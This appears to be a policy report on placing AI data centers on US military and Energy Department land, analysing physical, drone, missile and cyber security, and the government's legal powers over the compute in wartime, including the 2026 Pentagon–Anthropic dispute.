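The Energy Department's nuclear sites have nested security zones. Savannah River has an outer boundary, tighter zones around particular buildings, and the strictest protection around weapons materials. A data center would almost certainly stand in the outermost zone. It would benefit from the site's empty land and patrols, but in an emergency the armed guards would have to protect the plutonium and tritium first. In Ohio, SB Energy plans to put most of OpenAI's buildings on private land, where federal guards would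 not normally patrol.

The government could require stronger protection in a lease. A federal landlord may keep inspection rights and often imposes security rules throughout construction and operation, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026). Biden's order would have required such rules for frontier data centers, but Trump's order left them to each agency. The Air Force made bidders prove that they had built three AI data centers of at least 100 megawatts each in the previous three years, Defense One reported. That record is good evidence that a company can build quickly, but weak evidence that it can keep out spies.

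### What tenants bring onto a base

Building a large data center takes thousands of people. Roughly 6,000 worked on OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, in 2025. If 5,000 workers arrived at a base within an hour, two to a vehicle, guards would have to check 2,500 vehicles. A guard who spent ten seconds on each could check 360 an hour, so the base would need seven lanes for the builders alone.

The check would also be fairly shallow, since guards at a base typically compare a visitor's identity with criminal and terrorism records. That could catch a fugitive, but not an electrician with a clean record whom a foreign intelligence service was paying to photograph aircraft.

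Stacie Pettyjohn, defense program director at the Center for a New American Security think tank, told Defense One that with so many people on a base "there is a lot of room for potential espionage, let alone sabotage." She was especially worried about Edwards, where the Air Force tests new aircraft, and feared that the government might never regain control of the land. An Air Force spokesperson replied that the service would take proper security precautions but did not list them.

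Commanders at the 19 bases do not seem to have raised these worries in public, and the general who runs Fort Bliss has spoken in favor of the data center there. This is weak evidence that commanders are content, because officers seldom criticize a policy their civilian leaders have adopted.

Moving the fence would remove much of the risk from builders, because they would never enter the working part of the base. The tenant's staff could still watch the runway from their own roof or set up an antenna to record radio signals. A 50-year lease also gives a foreign intelligence service plenty of time to recruit someone, and the tenant's subcontractors will change many times.

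Foreign-made equipment is another concern because manufacturers can update some of it remotely, and a large campus needs transformers, batteries and cooling controls from many countries. Duke Energy, a private utility, put batteries from the Chinese company CATL on leased land at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. Duke disconnected them in December 2023, while members of Congress were objecting, and later agreed to remove them. CATL denied that they were a danger. A gigawatt campus could need a hundred times as much storage as Duke installed there. Section 154 of the 2024 defense act bars the Defense Department from buying batteries made by CATL and five other Chinese companies starting in October 2027, but it does not cover equipment that a private tenant buys for itself.

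Being on a base can also create security risks for the data center company. Soldiers, visitors and military contractors would pass close to a building full of valuable chips, and the company would have no say in whom the military lets onto the base.

### Who may shoot down a drone

For 17 days in December 2023, drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to F-22 fighters. Ten months later, the Pentagon was still trying to find out who had flown them, although its spokeswoman, Sabrina Singh, thought they showed no hostile intent, according to WHRO (2024). Wittman (2025), a congressman from Virginia, told a hearing that the drones had flown "unencumbered" because the military could not respond quickly enough or on a large enough scale.

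Drones have also flown over other bases. General Gregory Guillot, who took over US Northern Command two months after the Langley incursions, told Congress that he "wasn't prepared for the number of incursions," according to The War Zone's *Mysterious Drones Swarmed Langley AFB For Weeks*. Northern Command counted 230 drone incursions over military installations in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the following year, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’* (2026). Part of the rise may reflect better detection and reporting.

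Officials disagree about how many of these flights are hostile. Representative William Timmons, who led a House hearing in the spring of 2025, described the flights as a coordinated effort by adversaries to gather intelligence, according to WTOP's *Unidentified drones remain problem for U.S. military bases* (2025). Guillot was more cautious, telling senators that the main threat was "detection and perhaps surveillance" of sensitive equipment, according to The War Zone's *Drones Over U.S. Bases May Be Threatening Spy Flights*. Photographs of a data center's exterior would give a spy little that satellites do not already show, but a drone that can photograph a cooling plant could also carry a small bomb to it.

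Destroying an aircraft is normally a federal crime, so a commander needs legal permission to stop a drone. Congress gave that permission in Section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Troops may track a drone, warn its operator, jam or take over its controls, seize it, and use reasonable force to destroy it, but only to protect a "covered facility." Until Congress widened the criteria in the 2026 defense act, such a facility had to relate directly to one of nine kinds of mission, including nuclear deterrence, missile defense, special operations and weapons testing.

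Several of the host bases fit that older list. Clear has a warning radar, Fort Bragg has a special operations headquarters, and Edwards, Arnold and Dugway are test centers. Fort Rucker, where the Army trains helicopter pilots, is harder to place. A purely commercial data center would fit none of the nine categories. The authority for special operations and explosive munitions sites was due to end on December 31, 2026, though Congress had already postponed that deadline twice.

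The Pentagon's inspector general found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important bases exposed, according to Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery*. By then Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had replaced about ten old memorandums with a single counter-drone policy, which he signed on December 8, 2025. Commanders may now act beyond the base's fence, according to a *Fact Sheet* from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The heads of the services may decide which facilities qualify for protection, and unauthorized surveillance of those facilities counts as a threat, according to the department's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*.

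The policy helps tenants indirectly. A commander who sees a drone near the boundary often can't tell whether it is watching the runway or the data center, and may bring it down either way. The commander's authority can now extend to a tenant's site even if the fence is moved to leave it outside. But the commander's job is to defend the base, and a drone that plainly threatened only the tenant might not meet the legal test. The Army would have a stronger case for protecting the Fort Bliss data center if the center handled Army work.

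Commanders also have to work around civilian aircraft. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told Breaking Defense that a commander must coordinate the defense plan with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and make sure any jamming will not interfere with nearby airports. In early 2026, a sudden closure of the airspace over El Paso, the city next to Fort Bliss, set off a dispute about counter-drone technology and aviation safety. A 3-gigawatt campus at Fort Bliss would be a strong reason to keep such equipment running, but the airspace there is some of the most difficult to use it in.

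The FAA has restricted drone flights over the Savannah River and Idaho sites since 2017. The restrictions will not stop a determined operator, but they let guards treat any unexpected drone as suspicious. *NDAA FY 2026* (McNabb, 2025) reports that Congress also gave the Energy Department explicit power in the 2026 defense act to track, jam or destroy drones that threaten nuclear sites. As on the military bases, a data center would benefit most when guards thought a drone threatened the nuclear work.

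Private campuses are starting to get more protection from drones. The same act, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, lets state and local police gain the power to disable drones that threaten critical infrastructure, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. McNabb notes that police must first meet federal training requirements, and that anyone who takes down a drone without the required federal coordination can face a penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. OpenAI's guards in Ohio would therefore have to rely on a trained police unit arriving in time. Any owner can use the military's advice on protecting buildings, which the task force published in a guide for critical infrastructure, according to C-UAS Hub's *JIATF 401 publishes guide to protect critical infrastructure from drone threats*.

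Many bases still lack the equipment and crews they need to use their legal authority. The task force spent just over $30 million on rapid purchases in its first six months, less than a thousandth of the likely cost of one gigawatt campus. *Air Force Issues Draft RFP for $2B GUARD Base Defense IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Air Force was still drafting a request for bids on base defense systems worth up to $1.98 billion. *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases* (Turse, 2026) cites officials who said recent attacks and threats had highlighted how vulnerable bases are.

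Unauthorized drone flights were still surging this autumn. In November, federal agencies signed an agreement on countering drones without endangering civilians (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). In December, Air Force officials described plans to use new drone-analysis software across the military (Vincent, 2026, *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*). A tenant may therefore join a base that cannot yet stop a drone.

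### Missile defense and Golden Dome

Most bases in the continental United States have no missile defenses on alert to protect them. The area around Washington, D.C., is the main exception. Fort Bliss, Fort Bragg and Fort Hood have units with Patriot missiles, which can shoot down aircraft and some missiles, but those units train there and deploy overseas and are not normally on alert to defend the base. Fighters on alert at a few airfields could intercept cruise missiles if radar operators spotted them in time, but they would protect a data center on private land as readily as one on leased federal land.

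The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that are meant to defend all 50 states against a small intercontinental missile attack, such as one from North Korea. A large Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm them. A military base such as Fort Bliss gets the same protection from them as the rest of the country.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defense program, now called Golden Dome, which is supposed to stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit. He said in May 2025 that it would cost about $175 billion and be fully working before his term ends in January 2029. Congress provided about $24 billion that summer, and the Space Force awarded its first contracts for prototype orbital interceptors later in the year. The 2026 defense act then revised national missile defense policy to match the program, according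 to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*.

Zoldi wrote in *Has the Golden Dome Arrived?* in early 2026 that Golden Dome might at first look more like a linked network of counter-drone defenses than a bubble over the country. If so, tenants on bases could gain better drone detection years before any missile protection.

There is no strong reason to expect Golden Dome to favor tenants on bases. Trump's order also called for short-range interceptors that could defeat an attack on cities and industry, and the Ohio campus would have as good a claim to those as Fort Bliss. Such interceptors protect everything in an area, whoever owns it. A Patriot battery can stop ballistic missiles within a couple of dozen miles at most, but that would cover most host bases and their neighbors. If the Army stationed one at Fort Bliss to protect the headquarters,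 it would also cover the data center, at no extra cost, and much of El Paso.

### Who defends a tenant's networks

The military's cyber protection teams mainly defend the Defense Department's own networks. Leasing land to a company does not make the company's computers part of those networks. If hackers broke into a commercial data center at Edwards, the FBI would normally investigate and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would help the owner recover. Military specialists could assist if those agencies asked. The response would be the same at a data center with no link to the government.

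A tenant that did military work would get more help but also have to follow more rules. Companies with defense contracts can receive threat warnings and some free protective services from the National Security Agency. The Army's portion of the Fort Bliss data center would have to meet Pentagon security standards, and military cyber teams would have reason to monitor its systems. Carlyle's commercial customers on the rest of the campus would still depend on their own cyber defenders.

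To judge how much a base adds, it helps to know what a thief would have to overcome. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND Corporation defined five security levels by the attackers they should usually defeat:

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually defeat |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who attack whoever is easiest |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
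| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND researchers led by Sella Nevo sorted 38 ways of stealing a model's weights into nine groups. Only one group covered physical break-ins, while the others included stolen passwords, software flaws, supply-chain tampering, and bribing or blackmailing staff. A base fence helps against break-ins, and vetting helps somewhat against corrupt staff. But most engineers with access to a frontier model's weights work in offices far from the data center and log in over a network, so guards at the base gate would not check them.

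RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach the fifth level without help from the national security agencies, and that doing so would take at least five years. Anthropic's May 2025 security upgrade aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders. The company did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that targeted it specifically, which puts its stated goal near RAND's third level. Google DeepMind's safety framework that year recommended the fourth level for models that could fully automate AI research, but the recommendation does not show that Google DeepMind has reached that level.

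Of the data centers on offer, only the Army's first preference in November, an isolated campus for Top Secret work, was designed with the strongest attackers in mind. It would have many of the features that RAND wanted at its higher security levels. Its strength would come from its isolation, though, and a company willing to accept the cost and inconvenience could build an equally isolated campus on private land.

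Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed amending the 2027 defense bill to address collaboration against threats to AI security, according to the Congressional Record. The amendment begins by defining antitrust laws and non-federal entities, which suggests it is meant to let competing companies share warnings without legal risk. The Senate had not voted on it when the Record printed the text. Such a law would help AI laboratories regardless of where their computers were located.

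### Which attackers each protection stops

A base adds most against people and machines that come close to the data center, provided that they do not come with permission.

| Attacker | What a base adds | What could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Thief who breaks in | Patrols, empty land and perhaps gate checks | A break-in that beats the tenant's own guards |
| Thief who hacks in | Usually nothing, unless the tenant does military work | Stolen passwords and flawed software |
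| Insider | A records check, if the tenant is inside the fence | Staff with clean records; engineers who log in remotely |
| Saboteur | Protection for buildings and for power plants on the base | Attacks on outside power lines, pipelines and cables |
| Drone | Legal power to jam or destroy it, if the base qualifies | Most drones, until the base has equipment and crews |
| Cruise missile | Nothing at present | Most missiles that get past radar and fighters |
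| Ballistic missile | Nothing beyond the national defense | A large attack |

Planners are more likely to overestimate a fence's protection against saboteurs than against other attackers, because much of what a data center needs lies outside the fence. In December 2022, somebody shot at two electrical substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for days. Soldiers at Fort Bragg, which borders the county, could not have prevented the attack.

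### One guarded campus or many ordinary ones

Guarding one large campus well means putting a great deal of compute in one fixed, publicly known place, so an attacker could gain more from a single success than if the compute were spread across several sites. Secrecy matters less to this choice than it may seem, because zoning records and satellite images reveal private campuses too, just as the Army has named its nine bases and the Energy Department gave bidders coordinates at Savannah River.

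Suppose a developer could build 8 gigawatts on one campus or spread it over 16 sites of 500 megawatts each. An attacker who shut down one site would stop all the computing in the first case and about 6 percent in the second. Dispersal therefore protects the developer against sabotage and missiles even if none of the sites has interceptors.

Theft works the other way, because a thief who copies the weights at any one site has all of them. Suppose each site that holds a copy has a 2 percent chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others. For *n* sites, the chance of at least one theft is:

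chance of theft = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^*n*

If each site independently has a 2 percent chance of having its model weights stolen, the chance of a theft from at least one of 16 sites is about 28 percent. RAND accordingly advised companies to keep weights on a small number of closely watched systems. In practice the difference would be smaller, since many thefts would come through the company's central network rather than a particular building. But a developer more worried about espionage than missile attack still has good reason to use fewer sites.

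Frontier training also favors large campuses, though less strictly than it once did. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers. Splitting a training run requires fast links between the sites, which saboteurs could also cut.

The main obstacle to guarding many sites is probably a shortage of trained crews and missile interceptors, not money. The Army had only about 15 Patriot battalions for the entire world in 2025, and commanders overseas wanted more than it could supply. If guards, counter-drone crews and network monitoring cost $50 million a year at each site, 16 sites would cost $800 million a year. That is well under 1 percent of the hundreds of billions of dollars it would cost to build eight gigawatts of data centers.

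The federal program could disperse American compute, since the sites on offer range from Alaska to New Jersey. But developers will choose among them for their own reasons, and OpenAI, the only frontier laboratory that has signed up so far, has put 8 gigawatts in one Ohio county.

A laboratory could keep its newest, unreleased model weights at one or two closely guarded campuses and run its older models at many ordinary sites. An isolated campus on an Army base might suit the unreleased weights, if the laboratory were willing to pay for construction to Top Secret standards and to lease from the Army.

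## Government claims on the compute in war or emergency

If an AI laboratory kept its newest models on an Army base, the Army, a possible wartime customer, would own the land. The tenant would own the building, and the chips might belong to a cloud company renting space from the tenant. The government would need a different legal power to take control of each. Most of those powers work the same way on private land, so locating on a base gives the government less additional control than its ownership of the land suggests.

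### What the government can do as a landlord

Section 2667, the statute behind the military's leases, requires a clause letting the Army or Air Force secretary revoke a lease at any time, unless the secretary determines that omitting the clause would promote the national defense or be in the public interest, according to FindLaw's text, current to January 2024. Counsel Stack's *Leases* lists only one later amendment, from December 2024, which expanded the forms of payment in kind and did not change the revocation rule.

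Few banks would lend billions of dollars against a lease that the Army could end at any time, so developers will try to narrow its right to do so. Long leases of military land often let the government revoke them only in a national emergency or after the tenant defaults. In *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson* (2026), the Department of the Air Force told bidders that its lease in Alaska would include government termination rights, national security provisions and protections for lenders. Such protections normally give a bank time to fix a tenant's default or find another tenant. They would probably help less if the government ended the lease because of a war.

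Revoking the lease would be a poor way for the Army to obtain computing power. The Army would get its land back and could make the tenant clear it, but the tenant's customers could delete their data and models, and the owner of the chips could remove them. The threat of revocation would be more useful, because a tenant that had spent $10 billion on a campus might sell the Army a large share of its capacity to avoid losing the site.

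The wording of the clause also affects who bears the loss. If the government ends a lease under a clause that the tenant accepted, the tenant may have no claim beyond what the lease provides. If the government takes the property without relying on the lease, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation.

A base commander also controls who enters the base. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a commander's decision to bar a short-order cook from a naval weapons factory without a hearing. A commander who shut out a data center's technicians would probably be breaking the lease, but the tenant might have to wait months for a court to agree. The Air Force hopes to move the fence, which would take away most of this power.

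The Energy Department leases land under other laws, mainly the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In its April 2025 request, the department considered a long ground lease or an easement and expected developers to accept all costs and liabilities. Its summary of terms did not cover revocation or wartime use. The Atomic Energy Act does not make revocation the default, so the department will have whatever termination rights it negotiates. At Portsmouth, those rights would cover only the federal acres, and most of OpenAI's buildings will be on other land. The department also asked companies whether they could share computing or give credits to its researchers, which suggests it hoped to get access by agreement.

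The government has a stronger wartime claim on any reactor that powers a data center. If Congress declares a war or a national emergency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may order the operation of a reactor it has licensed, or take back the nuclear fuel.

### Computing and electricity under contract

The government's most dependable claim is a contract the tenant has already signed, such as those entitling the Army to a share of capacity at Fort Bliss and Dugway. Section 2667 makes it hard for that share to be large, because a lease may not commit the Pentagon to paying more than $500,000 a year. The Army therefore cannot use a lease to promise large purchases of computing.

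Half of the 100 megawatts planned for the first phase at Fort Bliss would power roughly 33,000 chips, at about 1.5 kilowatts each. If the Army rented those chips at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, it would owe about $100,000 an hour and reach the cap in five hours.

The cap does not apply to computing that the tenant provides as rent, but rent for desert land is small compared with the price of computing. At $10,000 an acre per year, probably a generous figure, the 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss would rent for about $14 million, enough to pay for those 33,000 chips for about six days. The Army's unpublished percentage is therefore probably small, unless Carlyle is offering much more than the land is worth. For a large wartime share, the Army would need a separate contract and money from Congress.

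The Air Force has claimed less computing. In Alaska, the Department of the Air Force told developers to leave any government purchases out of their business plans.

The U.S. Air Force's right of first refusal on a tenant's electricity during a grid outage is a firmer claim, and it would also give the Air Force some control over the computing. If a data center needed all 150 megawatts from its plant and the base took 40 during a blackout, the operators would have to shut down about a quarter of the data center's load.

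### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies on any land. Its first title lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and fill them before other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Pentagon places about 300,000 such orders a year, mostly for weapons and their parts.

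Under Commerce Department rules, an official rates the order DO or DX. A company must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before unrated ones. It has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. If the order is for emergency preparedness, officials can demand an answer within hours.

A company may not refuse a rated order because it has promised the capacity to somebody else. It may refuse if the government will not meet its usual price and terms, or wants something the company does not supply. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. The act protects companies from damages claims by the customers they displace.

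The government is not known to have used a rated order to take over a large part of a commercial data center. But in 2023 President Biden used a separate power in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, to make companies report large AI training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

The president can also allocate scarce goods across the whole market, but he must first formally find that the material is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The statute requires these findings for controlling a material's general distribution, so the Pentagon could probably place a single rated order without them.

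Recent administrations have read "national defense" broadly. In October 2026 the Energy Department used Defense Production Act money to support a gas pipeline to New York and power lines in Virginia, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). An administration that considers a pipeline essential to defense could easily say the same of a frontier data center. But those companies took the money willingly, so these examples reveal little about how a court would treat a company that resisted an order.

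The government could also affect a data center by controlling its fuel supply. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule published on December 4, sets procedures, modeled on the Energy Department's, for priority and allocation orders on energy. A gas-fired campus could lose fuel to a customer with a higher priority rating, or gain it if officials decided that its computing mattered more.

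These powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended most of the act until September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in the stopgap funding bill, which is now law but runs only to December 11.

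If the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, but they can arguably place rated orders under contracts that already have a rating, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A rated contract signed in peacetime would therefore be more useful to the Pentagon than a general power that might have expired by the time war came.

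A House committee voted 41–0 in April to extend the act for five years but allow priority orders only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit would make it harder for the Pentagon to commandeer computing in peacetime, but it would hardly matter in a major war, when the president would almost certainly declare a national emergency.

### Seizure, and the steel mills of 1952

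Under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States may close wire communication facilities or let the government use them, in return for compensation. A data center's fiber-optic links would fit that description much better than its chips. Cutting the links would stop most remote work on the computers but would not give the government a working training cluster.

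The Energy Department can order power plants to run and direct where their electricity goes during a war or shortage. In January 2026, during a severe winter storm, the department let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers.

The main legal limit on outright seizure comes from a Korean War case. In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June that he had no power to do so, because no statute authorized it and Congress had rejected a similar power in 1947. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers said its procedures were too slow for the crisis. Congress let that part of the act expire in 1953.

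A president who wanted to seize a data center today would therefore need another statute. Older laws allow the president to take over a factory whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. These laws cover products and materials, so the government would have to persuade a court that computing time counts as one or the other. The government can also take land and buildings by eminent domain, even temporarily, and begin using them before a court settles the price.

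Compensation for taking over a data center could be very high. In 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, and used it until 1946 to wash soldiers' clothes. The company had no other plant and lost its customers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government owed the company for the lost business as well as for the use of the building. An AI laboratory that lost its main training site for three years could make the same argument about customers who moved to a competitor.

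| Power | What the government would get | How soon | Does it work on private land? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the lease | The land, without the chips | Depends on the clause | No |
| Reserved capacity | The agreed share | At once | Yes, if the owner signs a contract |
| First refusal on power | Electricity during a grid outage | When the grid fails | Yes, if the owner signs a contract |
| Priority order | Computing ahead of other customers | Hours to three weeks for an answer, then setup | Yes |
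| Communications powers | Control of network links | After a proclamation | Yes |
| Eminent domain | Land and buildings, perhaps equipment | After a court filing | Yes |

### If the Pentagon wanted half of a data center

Suppose a war begins in 2029, when Carlyle has a lease at Fort Bliss and 400 megawatts of chips are running there. The Army has a 5 percent share, or 20 megawatts. A cloud company operates the other 380 and sells most of that capacity to an AI laboratory. The Pentagon decides it needs 200 megawatts.

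On the first day, the Army can use its own 20 megawatts without asking anyone. For the other 180, a contracting officer has to go to the cloud company, because Carlyle owns the building but cannot log in to the chips. At the same assumed price, those 180 megawatts would cost about $360,000 an hour, or more than $3 billion a year.

If the cloud company already has a contract with the Pentagon, the officer can place a rated order under it within days. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have had such contracts since December 2022, worth up to $9 billion in total. A company without a contract might take two or three weeks to answer, unless the Pentagon could use the shorter emergency deadlines.

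The company could insist on its usual price and refuse to build secure rooms for classified work if it did not normally sell them. It could also offer 60 megawatts now and the rest in two months, if that was the earliest it could manage. Unless the order named Fort Bliss, the company could supply the computing from another state. The AI laboratory could not block any of this. It would save its training progress and look for chips elsewhere, when other companies might be doing the same.

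Refusing outright would be a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, which would not deter a company of that size. The government would more likely ask a federal judge to order compliance, and the company would also have to consider its other government business.

Technicians would then have to clear the machines and separate them from the commercial network, and security officials would have to approve them for military data. This could take months unless the Army had paid for a suitable hall in advance. A hall on the base with its own guards and approved wiring would save much of that time, which is probably the location's largest practical advantage. Otherwise, the Pentagon would go through nearly the same steps to get 180 megawatts from a campus outside Dallas.

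### What the Anthropic dispute showed about compulsion

If the military obtained the chips, it would not automatically obtain the models running on them. A laboratory could remove its model weights before handing over the machines, and the Pentagon would then have to run its own models or freely available ones. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was about what the military could do with a model it was already using.

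Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to accept a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it remove its safeguards. Amodei called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

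The Pentagon carried out the first threat. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later officials ordered its removal from the department's systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for "arrogance," according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Lin let the Pentagon stop buying Claude but blocked it from telling contractors to cut unrelated ties with the company, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

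In the narrower case, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold Claude's exclusion from military systems. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued in late November that the court probably would.

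Neither court decided whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to change a model, because the Pentagon stopped buying Claude rather than invoke the act. Anthropic could have argued that Claude without safeguards was a product it did not supply, which is a valid reason to reject a rated order. The government might have replied that removing a restriction only changes the terms of sale. The government would have a much stronger case for demanding computing time, because cloud companies already sell it to the public by the hour.

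The Pentagon chose to replace the supplier even though the dispute took place during a war. It could do so because other companies sold comparable models. If a government thought one laboratory was far ahead of the rest, it might be less willing to replace that laboratory, and would then be more tempted to compel access to the model's weights than to the chips.

### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet as a model

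The military already has a system for borrowing private equipment in wartime. Since the early 1950s, airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet have promised aircraft and crews by contract in return for the chance to compete for the government's peacetime passenger and cargo business. With the defense secretary's approval, the head of US Transportation Command can activate the fleet in three stages, ranging from a response to a regional crisis to full mobilization. The airlines then have a day or two to provide the aircraft, which their own crews fly, and the government pays agreed rates. The military activated parts of the fleet for the Gulf War in 1990 and 1991, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when it called up 18 airliners.

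A similar contract for compute might commit 5 percent of a company's capacity within a day, 20 percent within two weeks and half in a full mobilization. The company could sell the half subject to recall to customers who knew the risk, at a discount. Security staff could approve the machines in advance. The laboratory would keep control of its models unless it had signed them over too.

Compute would be harder to lend than aircraft. An airline that gives up 18 planes can cancel some flights, while a laboratory that loses half of a training cluster may have to stop the whole run. The military would also have to put classified data on machines that outsiders had recently used.

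Companies that planned such a reserve together might worry about antitrust law. The Defense Production Act allows voluntary agreements among competitors if the president first finds a possible direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. President Trump made such a finding on June 11, 2026, in connection with munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The voluntary agreement clause does not expire with the rest of the act.

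This model does not require federal land. Airlines do not have to keep their planes at Air Force bases, and a compute reserve could use any private campus with a suitable data hall.

### How a standing claim looks to an attacker

Under the law of war, a building can become a lawful target because of its intended future use as well as its present one. A contract that gives the Army half of a particular data hall when war begins would greatly strengthen an enemy's argument that the hall is a lawful target, even if it held only commercial work at the time. The government's general powers under the Defense Production Act add little to that argument, because they cover every data center and car factory in the country.

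Such a contract could also give the enemy a reason to strike early. In the Fort Bliss example, the Pentagon might need months to move its work onto the extra 180 megawatts. An enemy that expected the Pentagon to use that computing power later would do best to destroy it in the first days, while the chips were still serving an AI laboratory's customers. Unlike the airliners in the reserve fleet, which are scattered and can fly away, a data center stays at a published address.

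The Pentagon could reduce the danger by spreading its wartime claims over many sites and publishing only the total. The Air Force's approach in Alaska, with cash rent and no promised purchases, gives an enemy less basis for calling a data center a military target than the Army's does. The Army's first preference in November was a campus built for Top Secret work, which a company could hardly describe as an ordinary commercial data center.

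## How rival governments may read federal siting

A foreign analyst who read two years of American leases and announcements could conclude either that the US government is running a national program to build advanced AI, with companies as its contractors, or that it is renting out spare land so that private companies can build data centers faster. A government that believed it was facing a national program would have more reason to fear the new campuses, and perhaps to attack them or build its own.

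### Evidence for a state program

Energy Department officials have compared their plans to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. When the department chose its four sites in July 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called it "a bold step to accelerate the next Manhattan Project." Joel Bradburne, then acting head of the department's cleanup office, said in a press release that year that Oak Ridge would play a role in "what has been dubbed Manhattan Project 2.0," Pounds reported. The comparison sounds more literal at Oak Ridge than it would elsewhere, because workers there enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

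In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies." From abroad, a program run through such contracts might look a lot like private construction.

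Congress does not have to follow the commission's advice, and there is no public sign that it has funded such a program. American critics attacked the idea at once. The essay *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by a freelance journalist, called the commission's evidence "threadbare." Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model and preferred the Apollo moon program. Apollo was also a national megaproject, so a Chinese reader might find the disagreement less reassuring than an American would.

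President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a government AI program, on November 24, 2025. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." He told the energy secretary to build one secure computing platform to train AI models on federal scientific data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The secretary had 270 days, until late August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem. Trump wanted the mission to draw on national laboratories, production plants and "national security sites," as well as American companies.

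Some of that work is military. Genesis's first public challenges included nuclear weapons, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory, mentioned its work on the nuclear deterrent when it announced its support for Genesis in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

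Trump's Genesis order never mentions the leases, though an analyst could easily connect the two because the Energy Department runs both and some of the sites overlap. The order makes much of the work "subject to available appropriations," so it brought no new money. It also starts from government supercomputers, which are small by commercial standards. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, draws roughly 25 megawatts, while OpenAI has signed up for about 8,000 megawatts in Ohio.

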